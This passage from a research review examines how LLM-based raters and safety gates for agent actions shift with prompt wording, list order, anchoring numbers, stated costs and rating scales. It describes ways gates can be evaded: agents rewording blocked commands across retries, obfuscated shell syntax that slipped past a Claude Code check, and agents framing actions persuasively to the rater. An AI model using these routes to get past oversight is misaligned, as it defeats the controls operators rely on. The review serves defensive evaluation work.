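Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that changing a judge's prompt can greatly change its ratings of text. Six models answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each answer was harmful, using 12 different prompts with the same definition of harm. It judged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another.

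Some prompts asked for a claim-by-claim check and others for an overall judgement, and half gave the rater an expert persona. The phrasing mattered more than either of these differences. Among prompts with the same method and the same kind of persona, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. In that group, the strictest prompt addressed the rater as a "seasoned content safety specialist" and the most lenient as an "expert in AI safety assessment".

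Zhang did not measure jitter, the variation between runs of the same prompt, but it is very unlikely to explain a shift this large because rerunning a prompt does not change its expected rate. A more serious concern is that no independent annotators checked whether the prompts were equivalent. The answers also had no human labels, so we don't know which of the 12 prompts produced the most accurate ones.

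Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set and whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. Wording seems to matter most when the right answer depends on interpretation, such as whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Whether "clean up old branches" authorises deleting remote branches is arguably also a matter of interpretation, though Zhang did not test anything like it.

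The closest figures for agent actions come from *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested gates on 549 shell commands, 329 of them safe. Under one prompt, the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B stopped 17.0% of the safe commands and 63.2% of the dangerous ones. Under another, it stopped 11.3% of the safe commands and 67.3% of the dangerous ones. The two prompts were not rewordings of each other, so the comparison shows only that the choice of prompt matters.

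A developer who edits the rules after tuning a threshold should therefore tune it again. In Claude Code's auto mode, users can edit the block rules and the exceptions, which are in separate parts of the prompt. Nobody has published a test of how much rewording either one, while keeping its meaning, changes auto mode's decisions.

### Voting across several wordings

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models each rate the quality of dialogues, answers and summaries, using five wordings of the same instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Repeated runs of one wording had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Newer models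 were not much more consistent than older ones. Kimi-K2.5 had a kappa of 0.47, against 0.42 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The remedy is to ask for a rating with all five wordings and accept a rating only if more than half of the wordings produce it. On three datasets with human scores, the accepted ratings correlated with those scores at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for ratings from the original wording alone.

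Part of this gain may come from leaving out the hard cases. On scales with more than two values, more than half the wordings produced the same rating in only 59% of cases. When Subasic and colleagues used the average rating for the other cases instead of dropping them, the correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.61. A gate can't skip the disputed actions. It could send them to a human, but at this rate that would be about two in five actions, far too many for most agents.

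Using five wordings also requires five times as many calls. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first rating would match the vote, which reduced the average to about two calls and recovered 86% of the decisions. They did not compare voting across wordings with asking five times in the same words, so some of the improvement may come from asking more often.

### Do crude measurements exaggerate the problem?

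*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring. Simple scoring rules look for an answer in an expected form, so a new prompt may lower a model's score only because the model phrases its correct answers differently. When a language model did the scoring instead, most of the variation disappeared. On one newer benchmark, the ranking of models stayed similar across 12 prompt templates, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

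That study reworded the prompts of the models under test, not the scoring model's prompt, so it doesn't directly contradict the results above, but its warning still applies to them. By raw flips, GPT-5.4-mini would look like the least stable rater that Weng and colleagues tested, with 7% to 9% of verdicts changing under each kind of rewrite. Almost all of those changes are jitter, and the excess over jitter is 1.1%, which is not statistically significant. Unreadable answers and the uncorrected share of unreasonable flips also exaggerate the effect of rewording.

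After correction for jitter, three of the four small raters still had significant excess flips, at rates of 3.5% to 7.6%, and all four had significant excess flips on clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, had none. That result is encouraging, but one larger model is not enough to show that capability solves the problem.

The test has to use the rules that the gate will apply, because the rater that did best in the table may not do best under another policy. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, organised around ASSEBench's own categories of behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess among the small raters to the largest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

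### The agent's account of its action

An agent may describe its actions favourably so that it can finish its task. To remove this influence, Anthropic's auto mode gives the rater the user's messages and the bare tool calls but withholds the agent's own prose, its descriptions of the calls, and the tool results. Anthropic worried that an agent could talk the rater into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

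Anthropic also tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which lowered performance on its set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. This is the most direct evidence about real agent actions, but it is limited. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the drop, and a change on just one of the 52 actions would shift the result by about two percentage points. The test also added the messages and tool results together, so either could have caused the drop.

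A rater that saw only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so removing more text was not better overall.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a rater relying on the account alone can fail to tell an agent's faulty runs from correct ones. Mohammadi planted single faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, in correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. A rater built on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, saw only the request and this reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all the faults of these four kinds and flagged none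 of 100 correct runs.

The rater's instructions affected its ratings, as did what it could see. When the rater could see every step but was told to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on these faulty runs than on their correct originals. When it was told to check each step, the gap was 100 points. The two prompts set different tasks, so this difference is not a failure of consistency. But showing a rater the tool calls is not enough for it to reliably tell faulty runs from correct ones if the prompt directs it to the agent's summary.

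Unlike Anthropic, *AgentTrust* gives its rater both a description of the action and the action's raw content. If the acting agent writes the description, the agent's framing can affect the rating.

### The action itself

No published study appears to give a rater the same shell command in long and short forms, or as a command and a plain description, and compare the ratings. This is a serious gap because a gate's rules stay the same between calls, while the agent writes each action anew. Tuning the threshold can compensate for rules that make a rater slightly too strict, but no threshold can correct ratings that depend on which of two equivalent commands the agent wrote.

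Retries increase the risk that a reworded action gets through. In auto mode, a blocked agent can try another approach, and the system stops it only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. The agent has instructions not to work around a block, but it might still write a blocked deletion in another form. If each of three forms had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 49%.

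Gates based on fixed rules have already failed when commands were reworded. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in Claude Code, in which shortened options and an unusual way of writing spaces let commands get past a check meant to allow only read-only ones. A language model may handle such variants better because it can work out what a command does.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models can recognise risk when actions are written in different formats. *LatentTriad* (2026) used 800 pairs of a task and an operation, written in natural language, Python, JSON (a common data format) or a mixture. Small classifiers applied to the internal activations of three models from 2024 separated authorised from forbidden operations almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98) when their training data included all four formats. But the models did not state any ratings, and a model's written answer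 may not reflect the information in its activations.

The closest evidence on stated verdicts concerns text rather than proposed actions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used 300 answers to requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. A model wrote ten variants of each answer, such as a more formal version, a shorter one, or one with the conclusion first, and six raters judged whether each was safe. A rater's verdicts agreed across the variants 78% to 99% of the time.

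Raw agreement is misleading when nearly every verdict is "safe". A rater that called a random 1% of answers unsafe each time would agree with itself about 98% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this and, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. GPT-4o-mini, another model from 2024, had a raw agreement of 99% but an alpha of only 0.13. Harmful actions are usually rare too, so a gate's raw agreement could be just as high even if the few actions it rated "unsafe" changed almost at random.

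Some of this disagreement may be justified, because some variants deliberately made the answer's recommendation stronger or weaker, and a more confident recommendation to refuse somebody credit may be less safe. The figures also include random variation, because the raters ran at their default temperatures. Translation is a cleaner comparison, and ratings were inconsistent there too. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe although it had no warning either.

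One possible remedy is to rate several wordings of the same action. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) does something similar with descriptions of planned AI systems, keeping a predicted risk only if it appears consistently across paraphrases. That rule would make a gate too lenient, because one reassuring paraphrase could cancel a warning. Using the highest rating would be safer but would cause more false alarms.

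Liu and colleagues instead convert each command to a standard form before their gate evaluates it. Their software removes outer wrappers, standardizes quotation marks and spacing, and decodes some hidden text, without running the command. Fixed rules then decide most cases, and only the doubtful ones go to a language model. On 250 disguised versions of dangerous commands, the fixed rules did best against wrappers and unusual spacing, and worst against escaped or encoded text.

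## Do list order, example numbers and stated costs change the rating?

A rater's prompt usually contains other material besides the action to be rated and a set of rules. It may include other actions that need a rating, a list of risk levels, an earlier score, or the threshold that the gate will apply. None of this affects how dangerous it is to delete the remote branches, so none of it should change the rating.

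### Rating several actions in one prompt

An agent with three ways to clean up a repository can send them to the rater separately or all in one prompt. A single prompt takes less compute because the rater processes the rules and the conversation only once. But each action's rating may then depend on its position in the list and on the other actions listed.

In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how a passage's position in a list affects its relevance rating. Three models from 2024 rated each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, first one passage at a time and then all in one prompt, in the order a search system had returned them. In the single prompt, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave far lower scores than they had one by one, except to the passages at the very front. GPT-4o's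 scores stayed close to its one-by-one scores. A model that rated actions with Sonnet 3's pattern would underrate those late in the list, but the models tested are now old and the study didn't have them rate actions.

With 90 passages in the prompt, the models also largely lost the ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones further down the list. With 30, they distinguished them much more evenly across the list. Few agents consider 90 actions at once, but a developer who uses a model to rate a log of past actions might well put that many in one prompt.

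The other items in the list also affect the rating. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), nine open-weight models rated items in batches of 25, on tasks that included judging whether social-media comments were harmful and grading short answers. Regrouping the same 2,000 items into different random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for models with 14 to 32 billion. For the smaller models, that was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the change from renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction.

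For the five smaller models, AUROC hardly differed between batched and single ratings (−0.033 to +0.010). A small change in score can flip a case near the threshold while leaving the overall ranking almost the same, so a developer who checked only discrimination would wrongly conclude that batching is harmless. For a gate, the flips matter more than the ranking. The gate might allow the branch deletion when the agent lists it beside a disk wipe and stop it when the agent lists it beside a file read, or the other way round.

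### The order of risk levels and criteria

If a prompt describes each level of the scale in turn, a rater scoring a single action is still choosing from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the levels affects the choice. Six open-weight models rated the quality of summaries, stories and chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each model rated every text ten times, with the levels in a different order each time. Five of the orders were rotations (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1, and so on), and the other five were rotations of the reversed list. Every score therefore appeared in every position twice, and a model unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time.

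On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. If these tendencies carried over to a risk scale that runs from "low" to "critical", the same prompt would make Gemma's ratings too high and GPT-OSS-20B's too low.

The order of criteria also matters when a model rates several in one answer, as *AgentTrust* asks its rater to do for four kinds of risk. Xu and colleagues asked models for four scores per summary or six per story and rotated the order of the criteria. A criterion's score depended significantly on its position in 58 of 60 tests, which covered six models and ten criteria. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across models and datasets, and the largest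 gap was 0.80, on a scale four points wide. Qwen3.5-9B scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its own average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below it when the criterion came fourth.

Giving each criterion its own prompt avoids the problem and may also improve accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging all the criteria for a text together was less accurate than judging them separately in seven of eight settings. Judging them together also made the smaller of two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list.

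### What shuffling can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is to ask several times, with the list in a different order each time, and average the results. A balanced set of orders, like the ten that Xu and colleagues used, puts every item in every position equally often. It takes ten calls for a five-level scale and twelve for six criteria. Random orders worked about as well, and fewer are enough. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%, so most of the benefit comes from changing the order.

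Telling the models to ignore the order of the levels left the bias almost unchanged, as did asking them to reason step by step. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

Averaging over the order of the levels does not remove the effects of the order of the criteria, the other items in a batch, or anything that is the same in every order, such as a rater's harshness. Xie and Alanwar shuffled each batch nine times and took a majority vote, but 52% to 60% of the flips remained. They recommend rating ambiguous items one per prompt. The system can avoid most of the extra computation by storing its processing of the shared opening of the prompt and reusing it for each item.

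Korikov and colleagues viewed batches more favourably. When GPT-4o rated 30 legal passages together 15 times, in a new order each time, the averaged scores separated relevant from irrelevant passages slightly better than 15 rounds of one-by-one ratings did, with one-thirtieth of the calls. But they measured the quality of the scores across the whole set, and a gate has to allow or block each action, so Xie and Alanwar's advice seems safer.

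The list of levels normally stays in the same order from call to call, so if that order makes a rater slightly too strict on average, a threshold tuned on labelled actions already corrects for it. But the shift isn't the same for every item. When Xu and colleagues ranked four texts by score, switching from the fixed order to an average over the ten balanced orders changed the top-ranked text in 15% to 41% of cases. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, because whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do. The effect of the other actions in a batch is harder to correct for with a threshold, because those actions change with every call.

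### Irrelevant and earlier numbers

People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations at 25% after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and at 45% after it stopped at 65.

Numbers can enter a rater's prompt in several ways. When a gate blocks an action and the agent tries again, the record may include the first rating. The rubric may contain a worked example with a score. Pan and colleagues' rater can also receive a risk level suggested by fixed rules, although that level is meant to be informative.

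Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affects a model's rating. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". That score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

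Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw it. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Because many texts scored near 4, these drops changed decisions. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Ratings changed least on code reviews, the task most like rating an agent's commands, with an average change of 0.05 points.

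The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. On one creative-writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1 would answer 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when the prompt included any prior score, whether it was 1.0 or 3.9. The drop seems to come more from the information that the text had already failed than from the number itself. Even a note that the text was a revision lowered the score on this task, from 5.00 to 4.80. The prompts gave no sign that the scores were random, and in a real workflow an earlier failure would be some evidence of poor quality. Still, the result means that two identical actions can get different ratings because one comes with a record of an earlier attempt.

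Telling the model to disregard earlier scores does not reliably stop them from affecting its rating. An earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating of a summary by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, 0.46 with an instruction to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion first. The same warning worked when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance classes. Without the warning, seeing a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. The direct solution is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

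Do newer models resist anchors? Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number from an unrelated random generator. Each question came once with a high number and once with a low one, and the effect was

anchoring index = ln(high estimate / low estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

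An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved fully in proportion to it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120b had 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had 0.95.

But a model doesn't need an anchor when it knows the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors completely on known facts and followed them almost completely on invented quantities. Bose notes that this may be reasonable, because the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate. A rater can't look up the risk of deleting a particular branch, but it can use the command and the conversation to estimate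 it. It is probably more susceptible to anchors than a model recalling a known fact and less susceptible than one estimating an invented quantity, so good results on known facts are weak evidence about how anchors affect risk ratings.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots could also encounter numbers inside images. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed lines such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on street photographs and had six small models rate the photographs' visual appeal. All six models' ratings moved towards the printed number, and Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the number when it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Because the text reads like an instruction, the experiment partly tests whether models obey text in images. Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model, showed no significant shift when the photograph carried only a bare score such as "8/10".

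### Stated costs and thresholds

A developer may want to tell the rater how bad a miss would be, and Kudum and colleagues tested how this affects the probability it states. For each of 360 issues from public Python projects, they took one patch that had passed the project's automated tests and one that had failed. Four models, which the study calls reviewers, estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. The reviewers saw the issue, the patch, the surrounding code, and a "warning" or "clear" from a separate model that monitored the patches.

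The prompt also stated the costs. In one version, accepting a failing patch and rejecting a passing one each cost 1, and the prompt gave the resulting threshold of 0.5. In the other, accepting a failing patch cost 10 and the threshold was 1/11, or about 0.091. Everything else was identical, including the statement that half of all patches fail, so the probabilities should have stayed the same.

Across 400 patches, the ratings changed between the two versions of the prompt by an average of 13.6 percentage points for Grok-4.3, 14.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 15.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and 16.9 for Mistral-medium-3.5. DeepSeek gave the same rating under both versions for 31% of the patches, and each of the other models did so for 12% or fewer.

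Some of this movement is random variation between runs, so Kudum and colleagues also reran 40 unchanged prompts per reviewer. The table gives all changes in percentage points. The first three columns show the size of the changes, regardless of direction, for those 40 cases. The last column shows the average rise or fall over a set of 160 cases.

| Reviewer | Change with new costs | Change on a rerun | Excess (95% interval) | Average rise or fall |
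|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) | −6.8 |
| Grok-4.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) | +0.1 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) | −9.6 |

The stated costs moved the probabilities clearly more than a rerun did for three of the four reviewers. For every reviewer except Mistral, though, variation between reruns accounts for more than half of the movement, so the figures of 13.6 to 16.9 points overstate the effect of the costs.

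The excess is unclear for DeepSeek, but the last column suggests that the costs affected it too. Jitter should average out over many cases, but DeepSeek's probabilities fell by 6.8 points, with an interval that excludes zero (2.4 to 11.1). Surprisingly, three reviewers stated a lower risk on average when the stated cost of a miss rose tenfold, even though a lower rating makes a miss more likely.

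The reviewers did respond correctly to relevant information. When told that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, all four lowered their estimates, by 9 to 24 points on average.

Mistral often gave the threshold from the prompt as its probability. When the monitor had given a "clear" and the prompt contained the threshold for 10:1 costs, Mistral gave exactly that number in 37 of 80 cases. It never did so in the 80 matching cases with equal costs. When the costs rose to 20:1 and the threshold fell to 1/21, it gave the new threshold in 18 of 40 cases. The prompt gave these thresholds to 12 decimal places, so the matches cannot be coincidence. Mistral rejected the patch every time, as the prompt required for a probability equal to the threshold. It may have copied the number, anchored on it, or reached the rejection first and then given a probability that fitted it. The experiment cannot show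 which of these happened. The costs and the threshold always changed together, so it also cannot show which of the two moved the other reviewers' estimates.

### What the shifted probabilities cost

Kudum and colleagues then calculated the loss per issue at 10:1 costs. A reviewer that rejects everything loses 1 per issue, because it rejects the one good patch. The table's first column of figures shows the loss from the reviewers' own decisions. For the other two columns, one for each version of the prompt, software applied the threshold of 1/11 to the reviewers' stated probabilities.

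| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision | Probability stated under 10:1 costs | Probability stated under equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

All four reviewers did worse than they would have by rejecting every patch. Each issue had one failing patch, so GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, even though the prompt set the penalty for accepting one at ten times the penalty for a wrong rejection. Yet when prompted only for the risk, GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate probabilities of the four.

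Most reviewers applied the rule correctly. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 made the decision implied by their own stated probability in 88% to 98% of cases. The main problem was the probabilities. Replacing them with those from the equal-cost prompt, while keeping the same rule, reduced the loss for every reviewer.

That comparison shows where the loss came from, but it doesn't produce a useful reviewer. Under the strict threshold, using the equal-cost probabilities meant accepting at most 2.25% of the patches. The losses near 1 in the last column are what we would expect from rejecting nearly every patch.

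### Asking for the risk without the costs

The obvious remedy is to keep the decision out of the rater's prompt. In the modular design that Kudum and colleagues tested, the reviewer receives only the issue, the patch and the code, and outputs a probability of failure. Software adjusts this probability with a formula fitted on labelled patches, combines it with the monitor's score, and compares the result with the threshold. If the costs change, the operator changes one number in the software and leaves the reviewer's prompt unchanged.

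At equal costs, this design accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. That is better than rejecting every patch, but hardly better than asking for the probability and the decision together. DeepSeek's loss fell from 0.965 to 0.800, while the other three reviewers' losses rose or fell by at most 0.015. For the three weaker reviewers, the monitor's score alone was at least as accurate as the combination.

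At 10:1 costs, the modular design had a loss of exactly 1, far below the 3.74 that GPT-5.5 reached with a single prompt, but only because it rejected every patch. It would accept a patch only if the estimated failure probability was below 1/11. Half the patches in the test set fail, and the scores did not distinguish good patches from bad ones well enough to put any patch below that threshold. Separating the risk from the costs made the probabilities usable but did not improve their ability to tell good patches from bad ones.

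This failure may be less severe for agent actions. Most of them are harmless, so even a mediocre rater could place many below a strict threshold. But that would be because dangerous actions are rare, and the rater could still miss the few that occur.

The same separation can help when a rater receives a warning from another system. Suppose a monitor is right about 80% of failing patches and 80% of passing ones. By Bayes' rule, its warning should multiply the odds of failure by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a 50% chance of failure becomes 80%. Kudum and colleagues compared doing this calculation in software with asking the reviewer to revise its own estimate. Across monitors that were right 55%, 80% and 95% of the time, the software gave more accurate probabilities in 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and monitor.

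Kudum and colleagues suggest that a single prompt might also work in place of two separate calls, if the rater had to commit to a probability before seeing the costs. A developer could test such a prompt the same way, by changing only the costs and comparing the resulting shift with the variation between reruns.

### Why policy dependence is worse than miscalibration

A miscalibrated rater can still be useful if its errors are stable, because an operator with enough labelled actions can correct the ratings or adjust the threshold, as with Rater B.

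Policy dependence undermines that correction, because the meaning of a rating changes with the costs in the prompt. Suppose an operator starts with equal costs and a threshold of 0.5, and the rater rates the branch deletion 0.20, so the gate runs it. After a colleague loses work, the operator decides that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 0.091 and should stop the deletion. But the operator also updates the costs in the prompt, and the rater now rates the same deletion 0.08. The gate still runs it, even though the operator has made the policy stricter.

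The operator cannot use the labelled actions to fix this either, because their ratings came from the old prompt. The operator has to collect new ratings after every change in costs. A gate that sets a different threshold for each action would need a separate correction for each threshold stated in the prompt. Ratings from two teams with different costs are not comparable, even if both teams use the same model.

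An operator who never changes the costs in the prompt avoids most of this problem, because the shift becomes part of the rater's ordinary miscalibration and a tuned threshold can allow for it. Leaving the costs and the threshold out of the prompt is still simpler. Even then, the action itself can indicate how much damage it would do, and the experiment doesn't rule out that this alone raises or lowers the probability the rater states.

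## How does the choice of scale or words shape the rating?

A prompt for a rater also has to specify the form of the answer. Turan's rater returns a whole number from 0 to 100, Anthropic's survey of tool calls used 1 to 10, and OpenHands uses words. In practice, the format changes the judgement, so a rater that gives an action 70 out of 100 may not give it 7 out of 10 or 14 out of 20.

### Clustering on round numbers

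In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of ratings | Answers correct at that number | Numbers used | AUROC |
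|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 | 0.74 |

The AUROC, here for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, stays fairly high, so a rater can rank cases usefully with very few numbers.

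The clustering persists when sampling is random. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 88% of the time, although only about a fifth of the numbers on the scale are multiples of five. Dai and Wang suspect that models favour these numbers because they are common in training text, but did not measure how often they appear there.

In all of these ratings, the models were rating their confidence in their own answers. Risk ratings of mostly harmless actions would probably cluster at other numbers. But clustering is not limited to confidence ratings. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same clustering when models scored political texts.

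### Thresholds between two favourite numbers

Suppose a rater gives nearly every action a 10, 20, 40, 70 or 85, and the gate has a threshold of 50. The operator wants fewer misses and lowers the threshold to 45, then to 41. Nothing changes, because no action has a rating between 41 and 49. At 40, the gate stops every action rated 40, which could be hundreds a day, and the operator can't set a threshold that stops only some of them.

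The jumps can be very large. If a rater's risk ratings were distributed like GPT-5.2's confidence ratings, raising the threshold from 95 to 96 would let through another 42% of all actions. With a rater that uses 21 numbers, an operator's thresholds can produce at most 22 different gates.

Because the ratings cluster, an operator who tunes a threshold on labelled actions will find that a range of thresholds gives the same errors. The middle of that range is probably the best choice. In the example above, a threshold of 55 would still work if the ratings shifted slightly, but a threshold of 40 or 41 would not.

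Developers also tend to choose round numbers for cut-offs, which makes the problem worse. If many actions score exactly 80, the first Codex reviewer's cut-off, the choice between "below 80" and "80 or below" determines the outcome for all of them. Scores that fall into two of Pan and colleagues' risk bands may also be common.

The ECE of a rater that favours a few numbers depends on how its answers are binned, as it did for Rater B. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

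### Shorter ranges and odd ranges

Dai and Wang repeated the test with scales of different lengths, always asking for whole numbers. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how well they could, given the model's performance on the questions. A value of 1 means that the ratings carry all the information available, and 0 means that they carry none. Across the six models and an older one, Llama-3-8B, the averages were:

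| Scale | Mean efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

All seven models did significantly better with a 0–20 scale than with a 0–100 scale, though the gain was small for the best model, GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92). The advantage held at three temperatures for the two models tested for temperature, and under two prompt variations for GPT-5.2.

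The short scales may have done poorly partly because of how efficiency was measured. To calculate it, Dai and Wang split the ratings into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 5, only a 5 counts as high confidence at either cutoff. The scales might rank differently for a gate with a threshold near the middle of the scale.

Unusual ranges made GPT-5.2 use round numbers less often but didn't eliminate them. Multiples of five made up 94% of its ratings on the standard scale, 77% on a scale from 0 to 73, and 58% on a scale from 3 to 38. On the 3 to 38 scale, however, efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.72, and some models gave ratings outside the range. 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were well outside it, and a gate would have to treat such ratings as errors.

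Raising the bottom of the scale did not help either. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, the models' ratings stayed near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. Stretching or shifting the scale will not give developers finer distinctions.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested how much a score depends on the scale when the text stays the same. Five small or low-cost models from 2026 scored the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used 16 scales, which differed in three ways:

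- the format, either whole numbers only or decimals allowed
- the range, with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- the sign, with zero either in the middle (such as −10 to 10) or no negative numbers at all (such as 0 to 20).

To compare scales, Jo and colleagues converted each score *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* to a position between 0 and 1:

*z* = (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

They then compared pairs of scales that differed only in format, range or sign. Changing only the format or only the range moved a text's position by 0.098 on average, and changing only the sign moved it by 0.085. When they divided the positions into equal thirds (low, middle and high), each kind of change moved 18% to 20% of the texts into a different third.

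Rounding makes some of this movement unavoidable. Whole-number ratings on a three-point scale can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 when converted to a 0–1 range. If scores were spread evenly, rounding to these values would move them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues found when they switched formats on three-point scales. But on 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013, and scores still moved by 0.078. The figures also include random variation between runs, which could be substantial because the three open models ran at temperature 1.

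Toxicity scores changed the most. Depending on the kind of change, 29% to 40% of comments moved to a different third of the scale, compared with 13% to 15% of news sentences and 8% to 10% of reviews. The share of comments in the top third was 12% to 22% when the scale allowed decimals but no negative numbers, and 47% to 52% when zero was in the middle, a shift too one-sided for jitter to produce.

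This probably happens because models treat zero as "not toxic" even when the prompt assigns that meaning to the lowest number. A mildly toxic comment might then get a 4 on either scale. That rating is 20% of the way up a scale from 0 to 20, in the lowest third, but 70% of the way up a scale from −10 to 10, in the highest third.

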